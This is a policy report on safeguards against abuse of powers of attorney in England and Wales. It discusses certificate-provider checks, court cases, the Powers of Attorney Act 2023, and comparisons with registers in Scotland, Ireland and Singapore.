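Lush preferred deputies, and Safeguarding Warwickshire's *Warning over power of attorney risks* (2017) summarises his case. A deputy must list the person's assets at the start, file accounts every year and provide a security bond, which can replace money that the deputy misuses. Lush thought these protections were worth their cost of £320 a year. The BBC illustrated the risk with the story of Frank, who had moved into a care home. The man handling his affairs sold Frank's house and moved to France with the proceeds.

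The ministry, which includes the OPG, responded by stressing the safety of vulnerable people. Lawyers put more weight on choice. The law firm Irwin Mitchell accepted that donors should know more about the risks, but pointed out that they choose their attorneys while they still have capacity. An application for a deputy comes after the person has lost capacity. The Transparency Project (2017) complained that commentators had paid too little attention to the OPG's published figures on abuse.

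Lush was right about the difference in supervision, but his caseload was a poor guide to how often powers go wrong, since judges mostly see families in trouble. Donors who have someone they trust may reasonably prefer the LPA, which also saves the yearly cost if they never lose capacity. His advice makes more sense for someone whose only available attorney is short of money or at odds with the rest of the family.

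### What the later figures can show

The OPG's next figures seemed to support him. According to Caldwell, it asked the Court of Protection to censure or remove attorneys 721 times in 2018/19, up from 465 the year before. Investigations rose from 1,871 to 2,883. King pointed out that applications to register powers had grown by only 6 per cent over a similar period. He thought misconduct was hard to detect and that the known cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg".

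He may have been right about the iceberg, but these figures are weak evidence that attorneys were behaving worse. Court applications rose by 55 per cent and investigations by 54 per cent, so both years had about one court application for every four investigations. If misconduct had become more serious, one might expect a larger share of cases to reach court. The figures are equally consistent with the office receiving more reports, or investigating more of them, and finding much the same mix of cases as before. The growth in registration applications is also a poor comparison, because the OPG can receive complaints about any power already on the register.

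The later fall is just as hard to interpret. The Office of the Public Guardian filed 431 court applications in 2025/26, down from 509 the year before, but these totals include cases against deputies. The Office had also moved from filing all cases against the same attorney or deputy together to usually filing a few test cases first and waiting for the result.

After cleaning up its records, the OPG revised its count of completed investigations for 2024/25 from 3,465 to 2,959 and said that the percentages it had published for their outcomes were wrong. In 2025/26, 82 per cent of investigations ended with no further action. That figure covers both cases with no evidence of a problem and cases in which the investigation itself put things right, so it does not measure how many concerns were unfounded.

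The register doesn't show which powers are in use, and it probably still lists donors who have died. Ann Stanyer, a lawyer writing in the *Law Gazette*, proposes that banks tell the OPG whenever an attorney registers a power with them, so that the OPG can make random checks on powers in use. If the OPG checked a large enough sample and published the results, it could estimate how many attorneys misuse their powers without waiting for a relative to complain.

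## The certificate provider's check at signing in England

The English procedure for making a lasting power requires only one person, the certificate provider, to find out whether the donor understands the document and wants it. The certificate is an opinion about the moment when the donor signs. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs*, a commentary on the leading judgment, quotes the three matters that it must cover:

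- The donor understands the purpose of the power and the scope of the authority it gives.
- Nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to induce her to make it.
- Nothing else would prevent the document from creating a lasting power.

This wording does not mention mental capacity. Judges have assumed that the provider considers it, but attempts to add this to the Act while the Powers of Attorney Act 2023 was going through Parliament failed. Understanding also requires more than capacity. A donor of sound mind may not know what powers she has given her son if he filled in the form and she signed it without reading it.

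### Who may certify

The *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007) allow two kinds of certificate provider. The donor can choose someone who has known her personally for at least two years, and the regulations don't require that person to have any particular competence. Or she can choose someone who reasonably considers himself competent to judge the three matters because of his professional skills and expertise. Various people can qualify this way, and the regulations give as examples registered health professionals, lawyers, registered social workers and independent mental capacity advocates, who represent people in decisions about their care.

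Some people cannot certify whichever route they use:

- relatives of the donor or of an attorney;
- anyone the donor has appointed as an attorney, under this power or any other lasting or enduring power, even one she has revoked;
- business partners and employees of the donor or an attorney;
- directors and employees of a trust company that is acting as attorney;
- owners, directors, managers and staff of the care home where the donor lives, and the relatives of any of them.

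The list excludes people with an obvious stake, though it is not always clear who it covers. Mental Health Law Online's *LPA cases formalities* describes a 2012 case in which the Public Guardian refused to register a power because one certificate provider was the unmarried partner of an attorney, although the couple lived at different addresses. An attorney's oldest friend is not on the list, so he can certify if he has also known the donor for two years.

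### One question over the telephone

*TA v The Public Guardian*, decided in December 2023, concerned KA, who had a daughter, TA, and two sons, and was 92 when lawyers wrote about the case. According to Dunkley's *Importance Of The Duties Of The Certificate Provider*, KA made a power appointing all three children in June 2019 but revoked it in July 2020. In January 2021 she signed a new power over her property with TA as the only attorney, and in April she signed a matching one for health and welfare. The OPG registered both.

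The certificate provider was a family friend and TA's former mother-in-law. Wyard (2024), in *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*, reproduces what she later told the OPG about her conversation with KA: "I just asked her if she was happy about it, and she was." They had spoken by telephone, and the friend thought KA's partner had probably been in the room. KA had sounded cheerful and like her usual self. She had not said whom she wanted as attorneys or how they should act.

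In September 2021 one of the sons instructed lawyers to replace the powers with new ones that appointed all three children. The lawyer who visited KA concluded that she no longer had the capacity to make them. The OPG then investigated and asked the Court of Protection to cancel the two existing powers. Its enquiries suggested that in December 2021 KA wanted her children to act together, according to the law report *TA v The Public Guardian* (WTLR, 2024). By then her wishes may have changed, or she may not have understood the question.

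Judge McCabe held both powers invalid, and TA appealed. Her lawyers argued that the Act required a certificate and that the OPG had one. They said the provider could decide how to satisfy herself, because neither the Act nor the regulations told her what steps to take. They added that the law presumes an adult has capacity. In their view, the judge had struck down the powers of a donor who might have understood them, only because the provider had asked too few questions.

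This argument has some merit, because a family with a registered power needs to know that it will work, and they can't know that if a court may reopen a private conversation years afterwards. But if the signature was enough, a certificate would be valid even when the provider had never spoken to the donor, an awkward consequence that the Public Guardian's barrister describes in Parklane Plowden's *TA v the Public Guardian and duties of a Certificate Provider* (2024).

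Mrs Justice Lieven dismissed the appeal. The certificate has to state an opinion on three particular matters, so the provider must actually have formed one, and the court may check whether the provider did. Otherwise, the judge said, the requirement would become "a nonsense". She added that the certificate matters in practice because a court can set a power aside later only if somebody brings the problem to its attention, and in many cases there is nobody to do so.

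The decision does not settle how much a provider must ask. Lieven J did not have to set a minimum, because TA's lawyers did not argue on appeal that the friend had formed the necessary opinion. Judge McCabe had described the duty as basic common sense and nothing highly technical.

The result was hard on KA, because the court had cancelled her 2021 powers, she had revoked the one from 2019, and she could not make another. Anyone who wanted to manage her money would presumably have to apply to become her deputy. Nobody had to prove that TA had misused any of her money, because the case was about the certificate. The OPG had registered both powers without learning about the telephone call, which probably came to light only because the children disagreed.

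### A certificate provider with a fraud conviction

The friend in KA's case seems to have been careless. *Re AR, HR and MH*, a 2026 decision of Judge Hilder, the senior judge of the Court of Protection, concerned Robert Cornford, a self-employed will writer who certified powers as part of his business. Anyone in England may work as a will writer without a licence. In late 2020 and early 2021, Cornford certified a property power and a health power for each of three donors. The Public Guardian brought these six as test cases, with another 24 on hold.

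Rose (2026), in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"*, reports that Cornford, then named Robert Clive Pannell, was sentenced in 2013 to five years in prison for defrauding a company and its creditors. He changed his name in 2016 and then acted as a company director while banned from doing so. From June 2020 to January 2023 he belonged to the Society of Will Writers, a trade body that claimed to vet its members. The society told the OPG that it would not admit a fraudster, but it did not ask applicants for previous names or for spent convictions, which are those old enough that the law no longer generally requires people to disclose them. Cornford's conviction was not spent at any time while he was a member. He said nobody at the society had asked him about convictions when he joined. The judge found him evasive, so his account may be unreliable, but she told the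 society to close the gap that had let him in.

One of the donors had met the certificate provider at a market stall. He claimed to be a personal friend of another, but the judge found that all three had chosen him for his professional skills, so he had to meet the test of competence. According to Solicitors Journal's *Re AR, HR and MH*, she held that the requirement of reasonableness applies to the provider's belief in his own competence, and that a donor may rely on what he tells her about himself. She also held that being absent from the list of excluded people does not by itself make someone suitable.

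Cornford failed this test mainly because the judge considered fraud, a crime of dishonesty, incompatible with a role meant to protect donors. His 33.5 hours of training in basic estate planning did not help his case, and he referred to the wrong test of capacity. He told the court that he had already been punished and should be able to rebuild his life.

His unsuitability was enough to cancel all six powers, but the judge also ruled on two other complaints because of the cases still waiting. She found that Cornford had not satisfied himself of the matters he certified. He gave generic answers about what he had done and had kept no notes from the time. To check whether one donor was under pressure, he had simply asked the donor, with relatives nearby.

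The other complaint was that people might not have signed in the required order of donor, certificate provider and attorneys. The order matters because a provider who signs before the donor is certifying the donor's state of mind at a moment that hasn't happened yet. Cornford put "Do Not Date" stickers on the forms and told clients to leave the date boxes blank until he had collected every signature. The judge could see no reason for this except to let people sign in whatever order was convenient. The dates added later did not match the evidence, and she could not be satisfied that the order was right on any of the six forms.

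The court had no discretion to save the powers. 39 Essex Chambers' *OPG v PGO, MAB, MJD* describes an earlier case about a witnessing defect, in which Judge Hilder accepted that compulsory cancellation can seem to conflict with respect for the donor's choices. She upheld it because lasting powers are powerful documents and some people will inevitably try to obtain them wrongly.

Cornford's clients were entitled to rely on his word, but their powers of attorney still failed. Those who still had capacity could make new ones. One donor had lost capacity, and about five years after the signing the court decided to make that donor's temporary deputyship permanent. The concerns had reached Judge Hilder through a county court judge in 2023.

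The ruling also leaves an odd gap. If Cornford had been a genuine friend for two years, the regulations would not have required him to be competent, and their wording does not disqualify a friend who has a fraud conviction. He would still have had to form an honest opinion, but he would have met the first requirement he failed.

### What a competent check involves

In both cases someone else was, or may have been, within earshot. A provider should therefore see the donor alone, preferably in person, and should be wary if a relative finds reasons to stay. This modest precaution guards against an attorney who answers for the donor or whom she does not want to offend.

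The questions should be ones that the donor cannot answer with a yes or no, as the law firm Stone King advises. A sociable donor can chat convincingly for half an hour and still not follow what she is signing. She should be able to explain what a lasting power is, why she wants one, whom she is appointing and why she chose them. A provider might ask:

- What will your daughter be able to do with your money once you have signed this?
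- When could she start?
- You have two sons as well. Why did you decide on her?
- Whose idea was it to make this, and who filled in the form?
- What could you do if you changed your mind?

KA's friend would have learned far more from the third of these than from asking whether KA was happy. KA might have given a good reason for leaving out her sons, or she might not have realised that she had.

The provider also has to adapt the conversation to the donor. In *Public Guardian v RI*, a 2022 case, the donor had a learning disability and chronic schizophrenia. His mother consulted a legal executive, a type of qualified lawyer, who recommended a lasting power and then acted as certificate provider, according to Landmark Chambers' *Approach to assessing Lasting Power of Attorney capacity clarified*. Everyone later agreed that the donor lacked the capacity to make one, and he was unlikely to have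 had it on the day he signed. A well-meaning relative can steer a donor towards signing about as effectively as one who wants the donor's money. Elliot, in *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified*, concludes from the case that providers should record how they adapted their assessment to the donor's impairment and how they allowed for the influence of well-meaning relatives.

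Notes matter because a dispute may not start for years. Wyard, a barrister, advises lawyers to write down the questions, the answers and why those answers justified the opinion. A friend acting as certificate provider could do the same on one sheet of paper, dated that day. If the answers are unconvincing, the provider should refuse to sign.

### What the check can and cannot stop

A proper conversation between the certificate provider and the donor can stop someone from obtaining a power of attorney from a donor who no longer understands it. It can also expose crude pressure, and it makes forgery harder because a provider who actually meets the donor will find out if she has never heard of the document. But like registration, the certificate comes too early to stop an attorney who starts stealing years later, and the provider does not have to assess the attorney's finances or character.

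Pressure is often difficult to see even at signing, and it can work when the person applying it isn't in the room. A mother who depends on her son may tell a certificate provider she has never met, in private, that she is delighted to appoint him. She may half believe it, or she may have worked out that he'll stop visiting if she refuses.

Nobody routinely reviews the provider's conversation with the donor either. The OPG deals with 5,000 to 6,000 applications a day, according to a court decision cited in Kerr's *Judgment published on Lasting Powers of Attorney*. It receives a signed certificate, while any notes stay with the provider. The OPG accepted the certificates from both KA's friend and Cornford.

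It is also very hard to tell how much abuse the check prevents. The obvious measure is how often providers refuse to sign, but nobody seems to count refusals, and they may leave no record. If a doctor refuses, a relative can look for someone more willing to sign. Court cases include only the failures that somebody noticed.

When a certificate fails, the donor bears most of the consequences. Hunters Law's *Lasting Powers Of Attorney* (2026) points out that a defect may not emerge until the family tries to use the power, when the donor may be unable to make a replacement. Anthony Gold's *LPAs In The Court Of Protection* (2026) warns of lengthy, expensive proceedings in the meantime. Both firms have legal advice to sell, but what happened to KA and to Cornford's client supports their warnings. The certificate's validity does not depend on the attorney's honesty, so an honest daughter can lose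 her authority because of a bad telephone call she knew nothing about, and a thief can keep his if his mother had a thorough talk with her doctor.

### Friends or professionals

One response would be to stop friends from certifying, as Singapore does. Its mental capacity law closely follows the English model, but its equivalent of the certificate provider, the certificate issuer, must be a psychiatrist, a practising lawyer or a doctor accredited by the country's Public Guardian. That rule would have excluded both KA's friend and Cornford. It gives the donor someone who is trained and who could lose their licence for signing carelessly, though it doesn't guarantee that they will have a good conversation with the donor. Singapore shows that a country can run the stricter rule, but there appears to be no study comparing abuse under the two systems, so whether the rule reduces theft is unknown.

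The case for using friends as certificate providers is stronger than it appears from these judgments. Someone who has known the donor for twenty years may remember that she never trusted her younger son with money, and may notice that she is unusually quiet, while a doctor who meets her for fifteen minutes will do neither. Friends also usually charge nothing. But the friend most likely to be asked is often close to the whole family, as KA's friend was, and may find it embarrassing to question the daughter's plans.

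One law firm, QLaw, charges £125 to certify a form that the donor has filled in herself and £350 to prepare and certify the whole power (*Certificate Provider*). At £125 each, professional certificates for all the applications made in 2025/26 would cost about £199 million. The extra cost would be lower, since lawyers already certify many powers and could deal with two in one visit, but it would still be large, and some donors would put off making a power because of it.

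The same firm charges £1,200 to apply for a deputy. Counting only these fees, a £125 certificate pays for itself if it saves about one power in ten from failing, and probably far fewer than that fail now. The certificates would also pay for themselves if a professional's questions prevented one theft of £60,000 for every 480 certificates, but nobody knows whether the questions would prevent that much theft.

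A cheaper change would be to require every provider, friend or professional, to write the donor's answers on the form. Mental Capacity Law and Policy expresses the hope that new forms will make providers aware of their duties and help them to record evidence at the time. A form with five open questions would probably have prompted KA's friend to ask more than one. The completed form would also give an honest family evidence to show a court years later. A dishonest provider could invent the answers, but the OPG could use the four-week waiting period to phone a small random sample of donors and ask them the same questions.

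## England's plan for digital lasting powers

The *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* (2023) would let people in England and Wales make a lasting power of attorney online, with identity checks, but most of it is not yet in force. It became law on 18 September 2023. Two months later, a section allowing chartered legal executives to certify copies of powers took effect. The rest, which changes how donors make and register lasting powers, cannot take effect until the Lord Chancellor, the minister who heads the Ministry of Justice, sets a date.

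Law firms expected this to happen much sooner. Mayer, in *Powers of Attorney Act will modernise and speed up LPA process*, thought the Act would be in force within a few months of passing. Ridley-Hughes and Hayton, in *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, expected the rest of it to come into force in early 2026. But in July 2026 the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) was still working with the ministry on the service's design and the legislative changes needed before live testing. No launch appears to have followed, so at the end of 2026 donors still sign on paper and the OPG still does not check their identities.

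A guide to the Act by the lawyers Heald and O'Connell lists speed among the Act's main aims, but the paper system has already become faster. Registration could take up to 20 weeks in 2022, and by 2025/26 the average was about nine weeks. Because the new system would now save less time, the case for it depends more on whether it would prevent abuse.

### What the Act changes

The Ministry of Justice consulted on the plan in 2021 and published its response in May 2022. It counted 313 replies, including 123 from members of the public and another 37 from a campaign organised mostly by solicitors, so the percentages below are a poor guide to what donors in general think.

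There is surprisingly little about computers in the Act. It makes the register entry for an electronic power sufficient proof of its contents anywhere in the United Kingdom, so a bank would not need a paper copy. How people will sign is left to regulations. The other main changes are these:

- Only the donor can apply to register the power. At present an attorney can do it too.
- Regulations can require identity checks on anyone whom the document names or who takes part in the application. If somebody does not meet a requirement, the OPG must refuse to register the power unless the court directs otherwise.
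- The OPG notifies the attorneys, the donor and anyone else the donor has named. At present the applicant writes to the named people.
- Anyone can object to registration, and every objection can go to the OPG.
- If a document arrives with certain defects, the OPG must take whatever steps the regulations prescribe to put them right.

The first and third of these would make it harder to register a power quietly. Today a dishonest son can apply himself and not write to the sister his mother named to be notified. Under the Act he would have to pose as his mother to apply, and the OPG would write to his sister.

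The disadvantage is that a donor might sign a power and lose capacity before applying to register it. Her attorney could not then apply in her place. This would matter less if the online system sent each power for registration as soon as everyone had signed, as the ministry preferred in 2021. Two thirds of respondents said they would not delay registration anyway. But 28 per cent said they would, usually because they might want to change the document first, and the ministry left the question open.

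### What identity checks can stop

The Ministry of Justice intends to check the identity of the donor and the certificate provider. This should make outright forgery much harder. A nephew who forged his aunt's power of attorney would have to get past her identity check and also find a real person willing to sign a false certificate under their verified name.

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) never meets the donor, so how well identity checks protect against fraud depends on the method. A nephew who lives with his aunt can photograph her passport, but he would find it harder to deceive a system that compares the passport photograph with a live image of her face. The law firm Clarke Willmott reports that some lawyers fear digital powers will lead to more fraud, and the firm also thinks a lot depends on how tight the regulations are.

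If a son holds up a phone to scan his mother's face, she will pass the identity check even if she doesn't understand what she is signing or is afraid to refuse him. Only the certificate provider's conversation with her is likely to reveal either problem, and checking the provider's identity doesn't improve that conversation. An identity check on Robert Cornford, the will writer with a fraud conviction, would only have confirmed who he was.

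Identity checks also don't stop an attorney whom the donor did appoint from later taking the donor's money. In a case the Office of the Public Guardian describes in its 2026 report, a local authority complained that attorneys were neglecting a donor and making large gifts from the donor's funds. The attorneys would not produce accounts, so the OPG obtained records from the financial institutions and found that the donor was in debt. The court revoked both powers and appointed a deputy. Nothing in the OPG's account suggests that the attorneys were impostors.

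In the consultation, 82 per cent of those who answered wanted the attorney's identity checked, compared with 88 per cent for the donor's and 65 per cent for the certificate provider's. An earlier survey suggested that only 11 per cent of solicitors checked the attorney's identity. The Ministry of Justice has not committed to checking it, because banks and others already do so when an attorney asks to use the power. This seems reasonable, since an attorney who plans to steal from the account usually has to identify himself to the bank first.

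The ministry also chose fixed rules over a risk score that OPG staff could weigh against the donor's circumstances, because staff judgement could be biased or inconsistent. Seventy-two per cent of respondents supported fixed rules. However, an honest donor who cannot meet the rules may have to go to court.

There seems to be no published count of forged powers on the register, so nobody can say how much abuse these checks would prevent. They would probably prevent only a small part of all abuse, because most of the abuse that judges and families describe involves someone the donor knew and meant to appoint.

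### Objections from anyone

At present only the donor, the attorneys and people named in the power have a formal right to object. The Ministry of Justice acknowledges that the OPG also hears from local authorities and from relatives who were not told about the power. Giving everyone the right to object therefore partly brings the law into line with existing practice.

The change in who has to go to court may matter more. Under the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, people can object on grounds that regulations will list. The OPG must then refuse to register the power unless it is satisfied that no evidence reasonably supports the objection, or the court orders registration. A daughter with some evidence that her brother pressed their mother to sign could send it to the OPG and leave her brother or mother to apply to the court.

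An estranged daughter could also use this rule to delay a legitimate power. The ministry considered restricting who could object but decided that this would not help. Relatives make many of the malicious objections, but they are also the people most likely to notice that something is wrong, and the OPG can't tell malicious objections from genuine ones without investigating.

The bigger problem is that most potential objectors will never hear about the power, because the OPG will notify only the people the donor has named, and most donors name nobody. KA's sons, whose sister became sole attorney after a one-question telephone check, could have objected under the new rules, but only if they had found out in time.

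Objectors may also have less time once the donor has applied. The Ministry of Justice promised to keep a waiting period but suggested cutting it from four weeks to two, while letting people object earlier, as the donor prepares the document, which takes six months on average. This would help a relative who knows that the donor is making a power, but would halve the time for one who finds out only at the end. Many respondents thought two weeks too short and blamed the OPG's processing for most of the delay.

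Some respondents wanted to go further and let people warn the OPG before a donor had started making a lasting power. The ministry was interested, particularly in warnings from the police and local authorities, who may know that someone is already being exploited. But the Act's new right covers only objections that arrive after the OPG first receives notice of the donor's intention to apply. An earlier warning could still prompt the OPG to look more closely, but it would not by itself block registration under this rule.

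### Safeguards the ministry rejected

The Ministry of Justice turned down several stronger protections, including criminal record checks on attorneys. It reasoned that the Mental Capacity Act protects people's right to make unwise decisions and that the OPG is meant to be a "registrar of privately made agreements". This is a good argument against letting officials veto the donor's choice, but a much weaker one against telling her, for example, that her nephew has a conviction for stealing from an elderly neighbour and letting her decide. Having that information would arguably make her choice freer.

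Cost was the main objection to requiring a professional certificate provider, or a solicitor for the whole process. The ministry added that friends who act as certificate providers take the job seriously, according to its research with users. It also refused to bring back the old requirement to name people to notify, because it thought isolation among older people had grown since.

The ministry gave two reasons for not requiring attorneys to have security bonds, as deputies must. First, it thought that a donor who chooses her own attorney should also choose whether to buy a bond. Second, only a few companies sold bonds for lasting powers, and a compulsory rule would have sent them about 485,000 donors a year. The second reason would no longer apply if more insurers entered the market. The ministry promised only to give donors more information about bonds, which is a modest response given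 that a bond is the only item on this list that could repay the donor after a theft.

The last rejected idea, a fast track for urgent cases, would have been more likely to weaken protection. The service would have had to drop the waiting period and ask for medical or other evidence of urgency instead. About a quarter of donors had an urgent need to register, according to an earlier survey of solicitors, so OPG staff would have had to check a lot of evidence by hand. The ministry concluded that this could take longer than the ordinary route.

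The new system therefore concentrates on the period before registration. The ministry accepted that evidence of abuse often appears only after registration and that some bad powers "will slip through the net". It hoped to spend some of the savings from handling less paper on investigations.

### Remote signing and people who are not online

A witness must currently be physically present when a donor signs a lasting power. The Ministry of Justice asked about removing the witness, allowing one to watch by video, or using technology to produce some other proof that the donor signed. Among respondents, 69 per cent opposed the first idea, 58 per cent the second and 45 per cent the third. Members of the public on balance favoured the third, although many respondents said they couldn't judge it without knowing how it would work.

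One worry about witnessing by video is that the witness cannot see who else is in the room. Respondents feared that video would make pressure easier to apply and harder to spot. The ministry noted that people had successfully used video to witness wills during the pandemic, but thought it might complicate a lasting power, which needs at least two more people to sign. It preferred to keep looking for a digital replacement.

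In response to concerns about pressure, the ministry said that a witness only confirms a signature, so protection has to come from the certificate provider. Court of Protection barristers gave this some support, saying they had rarely known anyone to call a witness to the signature in a dispute over whether a power was valid. The ministry therefore proposed to investigate having the certificate provider watch the donor sign, which is not currently required. This would improve protection if both were in the same room, but if the provider could attend by video, someone pressuring the donor might be sitting out of sight.

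The other common concern was that older and disabled people might be unable to use the service. In its assessment of the effects on different groups, the ministry recognised that some older people have no passport or driving licence, and that women make more powers than men but are less likely to be online. It promised to keep a paper route, accept a range of identity documents and consider an interview with someone who could vouch for the donor. The Law Society's *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, a summary from the solicitors' professional body, also supports offering both digital and paper routes.

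The ministry has committed to a paper route, but the Act does not mention it. The paper route would need identity checks as strong as those on the digital route, as the ministry intends, because otherwise a forger would choose paper.

Keeping a paper option does not fully protect a donor who can go online only with help. Her most likely helper is the relative who will become her attorney. If he sets up her account with his own email address, he may also receive the messages meant to warn her. The ministry wanted friends and family to be able to help while leaving the donor in control, but had not yet worked out how. Sending every donor a letter as well as an email would be a cheap precaution, though a relative who opens her post could intercept the letter too.

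### The online service that already exists

One part of the digital plan did not need new legislation. The OPG launched Use an LPA in June 2020 so that an attorney would not have to post the original document to every bank. It works like this:

1. The donor or an attorney uses the service to create a secure access code.
2. That person gives the code to the bank, solicitor or healthcare provider that needs to see the power.
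3. The bank enters the code in a companion service, View an LPA, and reads the details of the registered power online.
4. The bank makes its own checks on the attorney and decides whether to let him use the account.

Banks sometimes still have to see the paper power of attorney or a certified copy. For the new digital powers, the Ministry of Justice plans to let organisations view the complete document, including any instructions that limit what the attorney may do, and treat it as a legal copy.

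The bank gets the details from the register instead of from a paper document that the attorney could have altered. A live entry can also show that a power has ended. However, it doesn't show what the attorney has spent, and a dishonest attorney can create a code as easily as an honest one.

About 1.4 million lasting powers and 337,000 enduring powers, roughly one in six of the powers on the register, reportedly cannot be used with the service. The enduring powers are a particular concern because their donors were already losing capacity at registration. Some of these donors will have died, but most of the others probably cannot check what their attorneys are doing, and their banks have to rely on paper.

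The service could also help show how many registered powers are in use, which nobody knows. Whenever a bank opens a power with an access code, somebody is probably about to use it. The OPG could count those powers and publish the total. The count would miss powers that attorneys still present on paper, but it would be a much better denominator for a rate of abuse than the whole register. The OPG could also select some of the powers it counted for the random checks that Ann Stanyer proposed, without waiting for the rest of the 2023 Act.

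## Registers in Scotland, Ireland, Singapore and Australia

Registers of durable powers differ on five points: when a power must go on the register, what the registrar checks, who can search it, whether an entry shows that a power has ended, and whether the registrar can investigate the attorney. Scotland and Ireland have populations of similar size but differ on most of these points. Singapore follows the English model closely. Australia's law reformers proposed a national register in 2017, but nobody has built it. In the United States, people generally record a power only when the attorney will deal with land.

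### When registration happens

Under the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000, an attorney has no authority to act until Scotland's own Office of the Public Guardian has registered the power. *Part 2 Continuing Powers of Attorney and Welfare Powers of Attorney* contains this rule and also lets the donor tell the office not to register the power until a specified event, such as her loss of capacity. If she registers it early, nobody has to tell the office when she can no longer check what the attorney is doing, and England's lasting power has the same gap.

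Ireland closes this gap with a second notification. The Decision Support Service, part of the Mental Health Commission, has registered enduring powers since April 2023 under the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*. Under the current rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Amendment of section 68 of Principal Act* (2023), the donor has three months from signing to apply for registration, or three months from completing the supporting documents if that is later. An attorney can apply only with the donor's written consent.

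The attorney activates the power by notifying the service again, which he must do when he has reason to believe that the donor can no longer make decisions the power covers. Under the rule in Better Regulation's *Notification to Director by attorney* (2023), two doctors or other approved health professionals must each state that she lacks capacity.

A dishonest attorney therefore gains less by hiding the donor's decline than he did under England's enduring power. The Irish register still lists his power as "not notified", and a bank that checks the register should refuse him. But the health professionals assess only the donor, so a dishonest attorney can complete this step as easily as an honest one if the donor really has lost capacity.

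Singapore, like England, requires registration before an attorney can act. Since November 2022, donors there have normally made their powers through a government website, which identifies them by Singpass, the national digital identity. The attorneys accept their appointment online, and a professional certificate issuer must certify the power. Singapore already has much of what England's Ministry of Justice has been planning since 2021. To increase uptake, Singapore has also waived the fee for citizens who use the standard form. High uptake would be a good sign that people find the system convenient, but it is a poor measure of abuse, because the total includes donors who signed under a relative's influence.

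### What the registrar checks

Scotland's Office of the Public Guardian checks the document and whether the attorney is prepared to act. It relies on a solicitor or another approved professional to find out whether the donor understands the power. The professional must interview the donor immediately before she signs, and must either know her or consult someone who does. In England, the donor can choose either a friend who knows her or a professional with the relevant skills for this check.

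The office returned 2,634 powers of attorney between July and September 2025, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Why power of attorney registration is in a jam in Scotland*, an update the office wrote for solicitors. The most common faults were clerical, such as names that did not match. The office also rejects a certificate if the interview and the donor's signature have different dates. This check does support a real safeguard, because different dates may mean that nobody spoke to the donor just before she signed.

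*Re A* (2023), a Scottish court case, shows the limits of the safeguards. In 2014 a woman appointed her son and one of her daughters as attorneys. In November 2020 a psychiatrist diagnosed early Alzheimer's disease and estimated that her short-term memory lasted five to ten minutes. In September 2021 a general practitioner who had never met her before decided that she could revoke the power and make another. The next month she signed a new power appointing all three of her children, and her solicitor certified that she had capacity.

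In November a psychiatrist concluded that she could not make any decisions about her welfare. The solicitor already had the general practitioner's assessment, so she was not interested in the psychiatrist's opinion and asked the Scottish OPG to speed up registration. The psychiatrist also contacted the office, apparently before it registered the power a week later. The general practitioner withdrew the earlier opinion.

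The son and daughter named in the first power had never signed the form agreeing to act under the second, so the sheriff, a Scottish judge, told the Public Guardian to delete the second power. The doubts about the woman's capacity were surely more serious, but the missing consents were easy to prove. Until the deletion, a bank that asked about her would have learned of a power that should not have been registered.

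The Irish registrar, the Director of the Decision Support Service, has more to consider. Under the 2015 Act, the Director must review any objections and make whatever reasonable enquiries the Director considers necessary. These must establish that the attorney is suitable and eligible and that the document is in order. This should help to keep out plainly unfit attorneys.

### What a search shows

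Anyone can ask Scotland's Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) to search its register, and the office aims to answer within five working days. Its *FAQs* list what it will disclose, including the attorneys' names, the type of power, the date of registration and, if known, whether the power is still active. The office will not disclose restrictions on the attorney or say whether a power is waiting for registration.

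Searches don't show powers of attorney that are still waiting to be registered, which is a serious gap while the queue is so long. Registration took an average of 224 working days in June 2026, according to the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Scottish Parliamentary Question S7W-01560* (2026), a letter to a member of the Scottish Parliament. A daughter could search in January, find nothing, and not learn until the autumn that her brother's power of attorney was already in the queue when she searched.

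Scotland plans to put the register online "around April 2027", according to *Power of Attorney*, a letter from the Public Guardian to two campaigners (Brown, 2026). Anyone will be able to search it at any hour to see who holds a live power of attorney, whether it covers money and whether the attorneys hold it jointly. Wilson (2026), in *Scottish Power of Attorney process to improve next year with more changes*, reported for MoneySavingExpert that access codes like England's would need more government funding.

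The campaigners mainly wanted banks to accept genuine powers of attorney faster. Banks can already check an electronic certificate online, but only if they have the certificate. The new register should also help relatives discover powers they haven't been told about.

Ireland's register is less open. The Irish Act lets prescribed bodies search it, as well as anyone who satisfies the Director that they have a legitimate interest. Guidelines from the HSE (2025), Ireland's public health service, describe three levels of access. The most basic confirms that a power exists, the next shows which decisions the attorney may make, and the fullest provides a certified copy. Individuals pay €5 for a full search and €15 for a certified copy. Every search request is recorded, so someone who used the register to look for victims could be traced.

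The two registers also treat revocation differently. A Scottish donor who wants to revoke a registered power needs another interview and certificate, and the attorney keeps his authority until the Public Guardian registers the revocation. The register should therefore reliably show whether she has revoked the power. It is less reliable when the power ends for another reason, such as her death, because the Public Guardian's office often depends on someone reporting it.

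In Ireland, cancelled powers disappear from the searchable register, and powers registered under the previous law, of 1996, are on a separate register at the Office of Wards of Court. A bank that finds no entry therefore cannot tell from the search whether a power was cancelled, never existed, or is valid and registered under the 1996 law.

### Investigating complaints

The Scottish OPG must investigate complaints about how attorneys manage the money of donors who lack capacity. Common concerns include unpaid care costs, bills paid late and refusal to provide financial information, according to *ASPire*, a presentation on financial harm to older adults (Brown, 2025). The office can obtain bank records without the warrant that the police would need. It can put safeguards in place, apply to the court to remove the attorney, or refer the case to the police. The court can also leave attorneys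 in office but order them to submit accounts or work under the Public Guardian's supervision, which seems sensible for those who are honest but disorganised.

The office cannot investigate while the donor has capacity, even if she is vulnerable. Its *FAQs* on investigations explain that its involvement ends when she dies, as in England. The office also does not recover money.

The Scottish Office of the Public Guardian received 152 investigation enquiries between April and September 2025 and began work on all of them within two working days, according to its *Investigations*. It received 70 between April and June 2026, compared with 81 in the same months of 2025.

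At the 2025 pace, the office would receive about 300 enquiries a year, or roughly 3.4 for every 10,000 of Scotland's approximately 900,000 live powers. The nearest English figure is probably the 12 concerns per 10,000 powers, though neither office counts concerns about attorneys separately. Scottish attorneys may be more honest than English ones, or Scottish families may be less likely to complain, but these figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

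Ireland's Decision Support Service can also investigate complaints, and it requires attorneys to report to it.

### Australia's unbuilt national register

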